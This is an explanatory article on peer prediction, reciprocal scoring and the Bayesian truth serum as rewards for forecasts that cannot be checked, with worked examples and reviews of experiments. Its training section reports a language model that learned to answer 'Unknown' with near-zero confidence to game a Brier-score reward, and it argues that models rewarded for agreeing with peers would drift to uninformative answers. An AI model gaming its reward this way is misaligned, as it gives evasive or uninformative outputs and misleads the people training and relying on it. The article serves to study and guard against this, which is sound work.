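# Peer prediction, reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian truth serum as rewards for forecasts that cannot be checked

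## Scoring a forecast when no outcome will arrive

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, by scoring each respondent's answer against the answers others give. Economists and computer scientists developed much of the theory from the early 2000s onwards for product reviews, surveys and image labels. Forecasters later applied it to distant risks and untried policies, and AI researchers have begun using it to train language models. Two well-known methods are the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted, and reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for coming close to the forecasts of another group. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms. Many come with a proof that honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that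 nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, but Lehmann found the evidence that they make people more truthful limited and generally weak.

### When the outcome does arrive

Ordinary forecasting doesn't need these methods, because a formula can set the forecaster's payment from the probability she stated and whether the event happened. But some formulas reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes with probability 0.8 that tomorrow will be dry, and her pay is the probability she gave to whatever weather comes. She earns 0.68 on average if she reports her true belief (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.80 if she claims to be certain of a dry day, so she will claim to be certain.

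A proper scoring rule is a formula that removes this temptation: it pays most, on average, for stating one's real belief. The logarithmic score does so by paying the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a fix that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) sets against the faulty payment above. For the forecaster who believes 0.8, the expected scores run:

state 0.60: −0.59; state 0.80: −0.50; state 0.95: −0.64

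Moving from 0.80 to 0.95 gains her 0.17 if the day is dry and loses her 1.39 if it rains, so at odds of four to one on a dry day she would lose on average. The scores are negative, but adding the same constant to every payment doesn't change which answer is best. The other common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by Good.

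Under such a rule, honesty is a dominant strategy (the best one whatever anybody else does) for a forecaster who cares only about her average payment. Lehmann advises against giving up this property wherever the truth is available. It holds even when checking is rare. Someone who wants forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate, but can afford to repeat only one, can choose that one at random and base payment on it alone. No forecaster knows which answer will count, so she has reason to be honest about all ten.

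### Questions beyond its reach

However, there must be some chance that the forecast will be checked, and the payment must come while it still matters to the forecaster. Many of the questions people most want answered fail at least one of these conditions.

Some outcomes are too far off. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that the questions most relevant to policy on such risks may take decades to resolve, by which time the answer may be of no use. A catastrophe can also leave nobody to pay the forecaster. Lehmann gives the case of an employee asked for the probability that her firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If it does, nobody will be there to pay her, so she does best to answer zero whatever she thinks.

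Other questions concern things that will not happen, such as how a year would have gone without a policy that the government adopted. One could ask forecasters for two conditional forecasts, deaths with a mask mandate and deaths without, and score only the one whose condition comes true. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why the difference between the two forecasts is not the effect of the mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still correctly predict more deaths with the mandate. Goel, Reeves and Pennock, in *Collective Revelation*, observe that conditional prediction markets, which cancel all trades if the condition is not met, work only because the forecasts might be checked. If everyone knew that the condition would never be met, traders would have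 no financial incentive to keep the prices accurate.

Some questions have no outcome, or none that can be used to score a forecast reliably. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004 manuscript, published in a journal in 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser mention the quality of a product, which no later event reveals. They also mention an admissions committee member with a veto, who can always make the outcome agree with her low opinion of a candidate by rejecting that candidate.

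### Other respondents as the stand-in

When no outcome will arrive, the asker can still score a forecast against other forecasters' answers, as peer prediction does. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, already does something similar as a temporary measure. For questions taken from forecasting platforms, it scores each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before, then uses the real outcome once the question resolves.

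A respondent's payment now depends on what other people report, so she is playing a game with them, and describing it requires a few terms from game theory. Her *signal* is the private evidence or opinion she holds before she reports, such as a diner's experience of a meal or an expert's reading of the data. The *common prior* assumption is that all respondents start from the same probabilities and differ only in their signals. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no respondent can gain by changing only her own. An equilibrium is *truthful* if everyone reports the signal they hold, and *uninformative* if reports do not depend on signals, for instance because everyone gives the same obvious answer.

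A truthful equilibrium is a much weaker guarantee than honesty being a dominant strategy. Honesty is a forecaster's best strategy if the others are honest, but it may not be if they are lazy or colluding.

The designer of a mechanism hopes above all that a respondent's evidence informs her about her peers as well as about the question. A diner who has had a bad meal has learned something about the restaurant, and hence about the meal the next diner is likely to get. Miller and colleagues call this property stochastic relevance. One respondent's signal is stochastically relevant to another's if different values of the first lead to different probabilities for the second. They show that when respondents draw their signals from the same uncertain source, the property fails only by numerical coincidence.

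### A two-answer example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and all respondents start out giving "no" a probability of 0.8. Each then sees one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer with probability 0.7. Their mistakes are independent given the right answer.

What should a respondent think her peer has seen? She works it out in two steps, first updating her view of the truth and then asking what that truth would show to someone else. Evidence for "no" turns up with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If she holds it, the probability that "no" is true rises to 0.56 / 0.62, or 0.90. Her peer's evidence then points to "no" with probability

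0.90 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.66.

If her evidence points to "yes" instead, the probability that "no" is true falls to 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63, and the same sum gives

0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.55.

| Her evidence points to | "No" is true | Peer's evidence points to "no" | Peer's evidence points to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| "yes" | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

So her evidence shifts her prediction about her peer by eleven percentage points. A mechanism that receives only reports can use only that difference.

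The table also shows why "truthful" has to mean reporting the evidence rather than the answer the respondent thinks more likely. Even a respondent with evidence for "yes" thinks "no" is more likely, so if a hundred respondents each gave their likelier answer, all would answer "no" whatever the truth was. If they reported their evidence instead, the asker could expect about 70 reports of "yes" when "yes" is right and about 30 when it is wrong, and she would know the answer almost for certain.

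These figures depend heavily on the assumption that respondents have independent evidence. Goel and colleagues assume both a common prior and independent evidence for their own mechanism, and call independence by far the more stringent assumption. Two respondents who have read the same misleading article will agree more often than the table indicates, and the asker will learn less from their agreement.

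### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest way to use a peer's report is to pay one unit if two answers match and nothing if they differ, a rule known as output agreement. Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced an example in 2004 called the ESP game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014) report in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that the game has collected labels for over a hundred million images.

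Under this scheme, if her peer in the two-answer example is honest and her own evidence points to "yes", reporting "yes" earns her 0.45 on average and reporting "no" earns 0.55, so she says "no". If her evidence points to "no", she also says "no" and earns 0.66 on average. Her best reply to an honest peer is therefore to ignore her evidence. Her peer can reason the same way, and once both always say "no", each earns the full unit every time. If both were honest, they would match only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The uninformative equilibrium is stable, takes no effort and earns each of them more than honest reporting would.

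In general, with two answers and evidence of this kind, paying for agreement supports honesty only if the prior probability of the likelier answer is below the accuracy of the evidence, which is 0.7 here. Such payments fail where a surprising report would be most valuable. Miller and colleagues describe a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has an excellent reputation. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if her reward depends on agreeing with that buyer, she will keep the bad experience to herself.

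Even a forecaster who is sure of her answer may do better to report another. Lehmann imagines a player of the labelling game who recognises an Iberian lynx but types only "lynx", because she doubts that her partner will recognise the species. Waggoner and Chen construct a harsher case with three possible states of the world, whose probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer is A in the first state and B in the other two. One player can tell only whether the first state holds, and the other only whether the third does. When the first player knows that the answer is B, she also knows that her partner probably cannot rule out the first state and so leans towards A. She therefore says A to match. Since she now says A in every state, her partner does too. Both end up always reporting A, although B is right 60 percent of the time and both players are certain of it in the third state.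 Entrants in Keynes's beauty contest similarly back the faces they expect others to back.

They prove that output agreement can reliably draw out only common knowledge, meaning what all respondents know, know the others know, and so on. They also prove two limits on other mechanisms that work without verification. None can guarantee more than common knowledge unless it assumes something about how respondents' information is structured, and practically all of them have uninformative equilibria too. The first result explains why researchers rely so heavily on assumptions like the common prior. The second leaves designers some room, since a mechanism can still give low rewards in its uninformative equilibria.

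### From payment to training

So far, the forecasters have been people who think about their pay. A score can also serve as a training reward for a language model, without anyone having to think about the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure clearly. The model receives a question about an event whose outcome is now known, along with news from before a cutoff date, and writes eight separate attempts, each ending in a probability. A proper scoring rule grades every attempt against the outcome. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If the answer was "no" and two attempts gave "no" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their logarithmic scores are −0.22 and −0.69, and the model shifts towards the kind of reasoning that led to 0.8.

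Training with the Brier score as the reward improved the average Brier score on 965 held-out questions from 0.186 to 0.165. But five proper rules produced noticeably different forecasters, even though all five make honesty optimal in theory. The gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was more than twice as large under the worst of the five as under the logarithmic score. Most of that comparison rests on a single training run per rule, so the exact ranking may not replicate.

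Sempere and Lawsen (2021) note in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that forecasting platforms offer incentives to people who already have other aims, such as wanting to be right, rather than training them from scratch. A model in training has much less to keep it from doing whatever scores well. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model had to name an answer and state its confidence, and was rewarded only by Brier score. It came to answer "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40 percent of samples, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned too little to be worth the risk. Adding a reward for accuracy gave better results.

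These experiments all had outcomes to score against, as did *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent on resolved questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes outcome-based rewards as sparse and delayed even for events that do resolve. If models were instead rewarded simply for agreeing with a peer's answer, the two-answer example implies that training would make "no" more common whenever the evidence points to "yes", because attempts that say "no" match an honest peer 55 times in a hundred and attempts that say "yes" match 45 times. If the peers were models in the same training, they would drift towards "no" as well and its advantage would grow, even if no model understood the game.

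Anyone evaluating such a mechanism, whether for people or for models, should therefore ask whether honest, lazy or coordinated answers score highest. A proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium does not settle this. What the peers know and whether they make mistakes independently matter just as much. Two respondents who always see the same evidence will match whenever they report it, and in the example they will both be wrong three times out of ten. Finally, the evaluator should ask whether an anchor outside the mechanism ties the peers' reports to the truth, such as a track record on resolved questions, an outcome score on part of the work, or a few answers that somebody has checked.

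## The peer prediction method of 2005 and its laboratory test

Paying for agreement fails in the two-answer example because a respondent whose evidence points to "yes" still expects her peer to say "no". Miller and colleagues' 2005 method lets her report "yes" without betting that her peer will do the same.

### Turning a report into a forecast

The organiser of the survey must know beforehand the common prior and how often each kind of evidence occurs when each answer is right. Respondents report their evidence without seeing one another's reports, and the organiser picks a peer for each of them. From each respondent's report, the organiser calculates what someone with that evidence should expect the peer to report, using the same two-step calculation as before. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to score this forecast against the peer's actual report, and pays the respondent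 according to the score.

In the two-answer example, a report of "no" becomes a forecast that the peer will say "no" with probability 0.66. A report of "yes" becomes a forecast of "no" with probability 0.55. Under the logarithmic score, the payments are:

| | Peer reports "no" | Peer reports "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| She reports "no" | −0.41 | −1.08 |
| She reports "yes" | −0.59 | −0.80 |

Compared with reporting "no", reporting "yes" lowers her score by 0.18 if her peer says "no" and raises it by 0.28 if her peer says "yes". Reporting "yes" therefore gives her a higher expected score whenever she thinks her peer is more than 39 percent likely to say "yes". With evidence for "yes", she puts that chance at 45 percent and expects a score of −0.69 if she reports truthfully and −0.71 if she switches. With evidence for "no", she puts it at 34 percent and expects −0.64 if she reports truthfully and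 −0.66 if she switches. She does best to report what she saw in both cases.

The general proof assumes that the peer is honest. A respondent's real belief about the peer's report is then the forecast that the organiser would compute from her true evidence. Stochastic relevance guarantees that different evidence leads to different forecasts, so if she misreports her evidence, the organiser enters a forecast she doesn't believe, and a proper scoring rule pays less for that on average. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but she has to trust the organiser to do it properly.

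Lying costs her only about 0.025 here. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply all the payments by a constant large enough to make honesty worth the effort of gathering evidence, or to outweigh a conflict of interest, such as a reviewer's friendship with the restaurant's owner. Adding a constant to the payments ensures that nobody loses money.

They also let respondents answer in turn, scoring each report against the next. But the last respondent has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The one before her therefore has no reliable peer, and the incentive to be honest fails for each earlier respondent in the same way. To prevent this, they have the last three report simultaneously and score them in a ring.

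### What the organiser has to know

Honesty depends on the organiser having the right prior. Suppose the organiser in the two-answer example wrongly starts from even odds, while the respondents still give "no" a probability of 0.8. The payments are then symmetric between the two answers, and the scheme again pays for agreement. A respondent with evidence for "yes" expects a payment of −0.72 for telling the truth and −0.69 for saying "no", so she says "no".

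Witkowski and Parkes, in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, call this reliance on a known prior critical. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, for instance by counting how many earlier products pleased about 70 percent of their buyers. An online shop has the records to do this. Somebody asking about human extinction, or about a policy that no government has tried, has no comparable past cases and would largely have to guess. The Bayesian truth serum still assumes that respondents share a prior but does not require the organiser to know it.

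Respondents may also misreport because they know something about how others will answer. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a grant panel who has her own view of a proposal and also some idea of how the computer scientists will see it. If the organiser asks only for her own view, the method uses it to forecast another panellist's report without her extra knowledge, and she may shade her answer to bring that forecast closer to what she expects. Miller and colleagues suggest asking separately about each aspect that such knowledge affects.

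### Better-paid ways of saying nothing

Even with the right prior, honesty is only one of several equilibria. If everybody in the example always says "no", each earns −0.41, whereas honest respondents average −0.66. Nobody gains by being the only one to switch to "yes", because that earns −0.59. Always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, although each respondent then earns only −0.80.

Moving from honesty to a constant "no" gains each respondent about 0.24, roughly ten times what someone with evidence for "yes" gains by reporting honestly. Raising the stakes doesn't help, since it multiplies both amounts.

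Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, proved that with two possible answers the 2005 method always has between seven and nine equilibria. Their formulas give seven for the two-answer example. In one of them, respondents with evidence for "no" are honest, while those with evidence for "yes" report it only 88 percent of the time. The average reward in this equilibrium is −0.64, slightly higher than under complete honesty, so a group can gain by hiding just some of its surprising evidence.

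According to *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009), when there are two possible answers and the organiser compares each report with only one other, people can always earn more by all giving one particular answer, whatever their evidence, than by all telling the truth. Giving the same answer lets them predict each other perfectly, which honest people can't do because their evidence sometimes differs.

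The better-paid answer can even be the less plausible one. In their example, four in five plumbers are good. A good plumber satisfies 90 percent of clients and a bad one 15 percent. Two clients each receive $1.54 if both report good service, $2.62 if both report bad service, and nothing if they disagree. Honest reporting is an equilibrium and pays each client about $1.40 on average, but if both always report bad service, each gets $2.62.

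To deter collusion, Miller and colleagues propose choosing the peers at random after the reports are in, watching for suspicious patterns and occasionally calling in an outside expert. The organiser can also charge each respondent the amount that some other respondent has earned, so that all payments sum to zero and the group as a whole cannot profit from colluding. However, respondents in the honest equilibrium then also earn zero on average, even though they have to gather evidence and those who always say "no" do not.

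### Paying for near-agreement

Jurca and Faltings address the problem by comparing each report with several others and paying the most when all but one of those others agree with it. Even a good plumber occasionally has an unhappy client, so perfect agreement among many clients is a little suspicious.

In the plumber example with four clients, a client who reports bad service receives 12.37 if exactly one of the other three reports good service. A client who reports good service receives 6.29 if exactly two of the others also report good service. If all four give the same report, they earn nothing. A client who disagrees with three matching reports receives a small amount, so each client in a unanimous group would gain by changing their report. Honesty is now the only equilibrium in which all clients follow the same rule without randomising. Such payments require at least four respondents.

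A cheaper version keeps the unanimous equilibria but pays participants slightly less in them than for honest reporting. It costs about 1.30 per honest report, compared with about 1.82 for the version that removes those equilibria.

Like the 2005 method, both versions require the organiser to know the prior and the accuracy of the evidence. The analysis also covers only two-answer questions and strategies without randomising. Jurca and Faltings prove that there are kinds of collusion that no payment scheme can rule out. If all respondents can assign each other different roles in advance, such as three who always say "good" and one who always says "bad", some uninformative equilibrium will remain, although the organiser can keep it from being better for everyone than honesty. If they can talk after seeing their evidence, no payments can make honesty strictly best. Once a client knows what the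 other three will report, one of her two possible reports pays at least as well as the other, whatever service she received.

### The Halloween game

*Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled online experiment on such a mechanism, with 1,988 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker played a child out trick-or-treating. In the game, a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20 percent of the sweets are M&M's and the rest gummy bears, or type B, where 70 percent are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks each child which kind she got and pays the children based on all their answers.

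The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting. They then played 20 rounds, or 30 in one condition, with the same companions. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received a dollar for taking part plus her average winnings per round, between 10 cents and $1.50.

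The researchers tested four peer-based payment tables and a flat payment. The first two tables compared each player's claim with that of one other player, as in the 2005 method. The next two used the claims of all three other players, following Jurca and Faltings.

| Payment | Honest players | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|
| Three players; $1.50 if both claim M&M's, $1.20 if both claim gummy bears, 10 or 30 cents for a mismatch | About 15% throughout | About 46% at "always M&M's", at most 5% honest |
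| Three players; $1.50 for any match, 10 cents for a mismatch | 32% at the start | 36% at "always gummy bears", under 4% honest |
| Four players; unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | 20% throughout | None honest, under 5% at a three-against-one split |
| Four players; unanimous claims pay 15 cents, honesty averages 50 cents | 16% throughout | None honest, under 2% at "always M&M's" |
| Flat 90 cents a round, playing alone | Two-thirds throughout | – |

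Under the first table, players would have earned 91 cents a round if everyone had been honest. They averaged $1.13 because many discovered that claiming M&M's paid better. In the first round, only 8 percent of games were at "always M&M's."

The second table paid equally for agreeing on either sweet, which the researchers hoped would make it hard for players to settle on one. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55 percent of sweets, and this small difference was enough to lead players to choose them. In the exit survey, players said they had deliberately settled on gummy bears after noticing the difference.

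The third and fourth tables stopped players from settling on a unanimous answer, but players did not settle on honesty instead. With the fourth table, this may be partly because honesty earned so little extra. Going by the published probabilities, a player with gummy bears and honest companions could expect about 39 cents for telling the truth and 37 cents for claiming M&M's. By the end, about a quarter of players were always claiming M&M's. A small reward can't explain how players behaved with the third table, where honesty had an advantage of about 17 cents by the same calculation. More than half the players there used a strategy close to tossing a coin, and the researchers suspect that many couldn't work out what to do with such a complicated table.

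The change in payment may not account for the whole gap between two-thirds and 15 to 20 percent. Players on flat pay were alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they could not coordinate with others or follow their example. The researchers also ran the conditions one after another, using earlier results to design later ones, instead of assigning players at random. The shift within games is harder to dismiss, because the same players abandoned honesty as they gained experience.

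It is less clear how far the result applies to other settings. Telling the truth in this game took no effort, because players only had to read the name of a sweet off the screen. Lehmann argues that this heavily favours flat pay, which gives people no reason to research a difficult forecast. Gao and colleagues agree that peer prediction may do better where honesty takes effort, and that repeated play with the same partners may have encouraged coordination. Kong and colleagues add that players saw only the payments, whereas a real surveyor would tell respondents that honesty is an equilibrium and encourage them to choose it.

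Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, point to another experiment from 2014 in which simple peer-based payments encouraged effort and workers did not appear to coordinate. They suggest that the larger number of possible answers made coordination harder. The Halloween game therefore shows that people can game such payments within 20 rounds without talking to each other, but not that they always do.

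### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues accept that the other equilibria exist and try, in two steps, to make honesty pay more than any of them.

The first is to choose the scoring rule to suit the prior. Every proper scoring rule makes honesty an equilibrium of the 2005 method, but the rules differ in how much they pay at the other equilibria. Kong and colleagues show how to choose a rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend at least partly on evidence. For some priors, this rule pays nothing for a mismatch, one unit for a match on the less expected answer and a smaller amount for a match on the more expected one. It doesn't solve the problem of constant answers, because a group that always gives the less expected answer would collect the full unit every time.

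The second step is therefore to fine a respondent whenever all the other respondents give the same answer. Her own report doesn't affect whether she pays, so the fine changes neither her best reply nor the equilibria. But members of a group that always says "no" now pay the fine every time, while those in an honest group of reasonable size rarely do. In the two-answer example, ten honest peers would all give the same answer only about 3 percent of the time.

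As with the other schemes, the organiser must know the common prior, here in enough detail to calculate the scoring rule and the fine. The question must have two possible answers that are not equally likely in advance, and a respondent who sees evidence for one answer must then think others more likely to have seen it too. There must also be enough respondents that honest answers are rarely unanimous. Two are never enough, but Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 are enough in a fairly unfavourable case, where the share of people with evidence for one answer could be anything from 50 to 90 percent.

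This is an improvement when respondents can compare the equilibria and choose one together, but it is less reassuring when they never reach one. Under the fourth table of the Halloween game, honesty paid more than either unanimous equilibrium, yet players averaged 57 cents with their mixture of strategies, more than the 50 cents they would have earned if all had been honest.

### When reward does the choosing

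Neither the proofs nor the encouragement that Kong and colleagues recommend can influence a learner that repeats whatever has earned rewards without reasoning about the game. Shnayder and colleagues simulated such learners. They took a large population in which some members are honest and others always give the same answer, matched them at random, and let each strategy spread in proportion to how far its earnings exceeded the average. This process, called replicator dynamics, is closely related to a standard learning algorithm that gradually puts more weight on whatever has worked.

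Under the 2005 method, the simulated populations tended to drift towards constant answers. When the evidence favoured one answer whatever the truth was, a much wider range of starting points led to the two constant answers than to honesty. The payments of Jurca and Faltings didn't prevent this. Complete unanimity is not an equilibrium under them, but populations settled very close to it, with nearly everybody giving one answer and a few always giving the other. Simulations based on real peer grading in several online courses also moved towards uninformative answers under both methods. Mechanisms that score respondents across many questions, covered in a later section, did better.

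In the two-answer example, a respondent with evidence for "yes" does best to report it only if she expects a "yes" from her peer more than 39 percent of the time. Among honest peers the figure is 45 percent, but every peer who always says "no" lowers it. Once about one peer in eight does so, she earns more by saying "no" herself, and the habit spreads. Similarly, a respondent with evidence for "no" does better to say "yes" once about one peer in twelve always says "yes". The organiser can move the 39 percent threshold by choosing another scoring rule, but this protects honest reporting against one habit only by making it more vulnerable to the other.

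The fine on unanimity would not stop a learner of this kind either. In the training procedure described earlier, a model makes several attempts at a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the peers' answers are the same for every attempt, the fine lowers every score equally and doesn't change which attempts are above average. A learner whose peers always say "no" would therefore still learn to say "no", even though it would be fined every time.

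## The Bayesian truth serum and its tests on survey respondents

The 2005 method needs an organiser who knows the common prior, and a group earns more under it by always giving the expected answer than by being honest. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a mechanism that removes the first problem and eases the second. In his Bayesian truth serum (BTS), each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The organiser uses these predictions in place of a known prior and rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

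### The two scores

The *information score* rewards the respondent's answer. If she chooses a particular answer, she receives

ln (actual share who chose it / average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean, which for *n* respondents is the *n*th root of the product of their predictions. If 30 percent choose an answer and the average prediction is 20 percent, everyone who chose it earns ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the average prediction is 40 percent, they earn ln 0.75, or −0.29.

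The *prediction score* rewards her forecast of the others. It is the sum, over all the possible answers, of

actual share × ln (her predicted share / actual share).

The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. If a respondent predicts 45 percent "yes" and 70 percent say "yes", she gets −0.13. The score is a form of the logarithmic score, so she does best to state the shares she expects.

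In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) give a respondent's total score as the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a weight. Honesty is an equilibrium for any α above zero. If α is 1, the respondents' scores add up to zero.

### Why an honest answer should look underrated

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the idea with a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so will tend to think it more common than people who have not. Suppose the exaggerators guess that 60 percent of respondents have exaggerated and the others guess 40 percent. An exaggerator who realises that opinions differ will expect the average prediction to be lower than her own, perhaps 50 percent.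 Since she thinks the true figure is 60, she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who has never exaggerated likewise expects "no" to be more common than predicted. The argument also works for people who know they are in a minority, because they will still usually estimate their minority's share to be higher than other people do.

Psychologists had documented this pattern long before. In 1977 Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Researchers at first treated this "false consensus effect" as an egocentric mistake, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational. A person's own opinion is a sample of one, and she has good reason to use it if she knows little else about the population.

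### The two-answer example with many respondents

In the two-answer example, a respondent with evidence for "yes" predicts that 45 percent of the others have the same evidence. One with evidence for "no" predicts that 34 percent have evidence for "yes". If a large group reports honestly, the results are:

| | "Yes" is right | "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "yes" | 70% | 30% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 41% | 37% |
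| Information score for "yes" | +0.53 | −0.20 |
| Information score for "no" | −0.66 | +0.11 |

No respondent can be sure which answer is right, so the predicted shares barely depend on it. The actual shares depend on it heavily, so the right answer is more common than predicted, whichever answer is right.

A respondent with evidence for "yes" gives "yes" a probability of only 0.37. She still expects to score about +0.07 for reporting her evidence (0.37 × 0.53 − 0.63 × 0.20) and about −0.17 for switching to "no". A respondent with evidence for "no" expects to score +0.04 for reporting it and −0.13 for switching to "yes".

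If everyone instead answers "no" and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares are both 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so everyone earns zero on both scores. Under the 2005 method, switching from honest answers to a constant "no" gained each respondent 0.24. Here the switch gains them nothing, but with α at 1 they lose nothing by it either, because honest respondents average about +0.05 on the information score and lose the same amount on the prediction score. With α at 0.5, honest respondents end up only about 0.02 ahead.

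A group that lies consistently can also score as well as an honest one. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, all the scores would stay the same. Lehmann notes that even mechanisms designed to resist collusion can't detect such a swap.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a group so large that no single response affects the shares. It also assumes that respondents share a prior, that their own opinions are informative about other people's, and that they use this information correctly. If so, everyone with the same opinion should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. In practice, respondents with the same opinion make quite different predictions, and few people can say what they would have believed before they had an opinion. An organiser could use the predictions to check for a common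 prior, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so.

### When the group is small

Witkowski and Parkes show that BTS can reward a false report when there are only three respondents. In their example, an item is good with probability 0.7. A good item gives 80 percent of people a good experience, and a bad item gives 10 percent of people a good experience. A respondent who had a good experience has an expected score of −0.45 for reporting it truthfully and +0.30 for reporting a bad experience.

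The problem arises because the organiser estimates shares from so few reports. To avoid dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero, the organiser adds one imaginary report of each kind to the reports of the remaining peers. With three respondents, only one peer remains at a time. Even if he reports a good experience, the estimated share of good experiences is only two-thirds. He predicted 76 percent, so "good" looks surprisingly rare even though everyone was honest.

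Witkowski and Parkes designed the Robust BTS to fix this for yes/no questions. It collects the same two reports and works with three or more people:

1. The organiser assigns each respondent two peers and takes the first peer's prediction of how common "yes" will be.
2. If the respondent answered "yes", the organiser raises this prediction. If she answered "no", the organiser lowers it. The size of the shift is half the distance from the prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
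3. The organiser scores the shifted prediction against the second peer's answer, using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The respondent's own prediction earns a second score in the same way.

Suppose that in the two-answer example she has evidence for "yes", while her first peer has evidence for "no" and predicts 34 percent "yes". Her answer raises this prediction to 51 percent if she says "yes" and lowers it to 17 percent if she says "no". The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so someone who knew both would put the chance of a "yes" from the second peer at 38 percent. That is closer to 51 than to 17, and under a Brier score the closer forecast always has the higher expected score. If the first peer also had evidence for "yes", she would again do better by saying "yes". Averaged over both possibilities, she scores about 0.05 more by answering honestly than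 by lying.

No respondent can receive a negative payment, and the organiser doesn't need to know the prior. However, the Robust BTS lacks the original's main defence against unanimous answers. If everyone answers "no" and predicts that nobody will say "yes", each respondent receives the maximum total of 2, while honest respondents in the example average about 1.5.

### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

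The proofs assume that respondents reason perfectly about one another. To find out what real people do, researchers need questions on which they can detect lies. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names, brands and technical terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to know one of those was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities saw 72 items. The BTS group was told that the scoring rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that the journal *Science* had published it, but not how it worked. The top third of scorers in this group would receive $25 each, as would a random third of the control group. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, 117 undergraduates took part online. Those in the BTS group were paid according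 to their information score on each item and saw the payment immediately. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item was now 25 cents.

| Payment | Experiment 1: real items recognised | Experiment 1: invented items | Experiment 2: real items recognised | Experiment 2: invented items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Control plus bonus for claims | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
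| BTS | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| BTS plus bonus for claims | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

BTS almost cancelled the effect of the bonus, and it made people more accurate even when they had no financial reason to exaggerate. In the first experiment, the BTS groups also spent about a minute longer on the questionnaire, so they may have been more careful as well as more honest.

Both the scores and being told that honesty pays could have contributed to this effect. The second experiment suggests that the scores may have mattered, because among people who had both BTS and the bonus, claims to recognise invented items fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 questions, as the payments came in. The third experiment isolated the scores by telling its 27 participants nothing about honesty or how their pay was worked out, and showing them only what they earned after each item. They too became less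 likely to claim to recognise invented items as the survey went on. By the last quarter, their rate was clearly below that of the second experiment's control group and about as low as that of its BTS group.

This is good evidence that people can learn from BTS scores, but the third experiment used fixed scores taken from the BTS group in the second. Members of that group had mostly been honest, so their scores worked like an answer key. The third experiment therefore could not show whether people scored against one another would learn to answer honestly without being told to.

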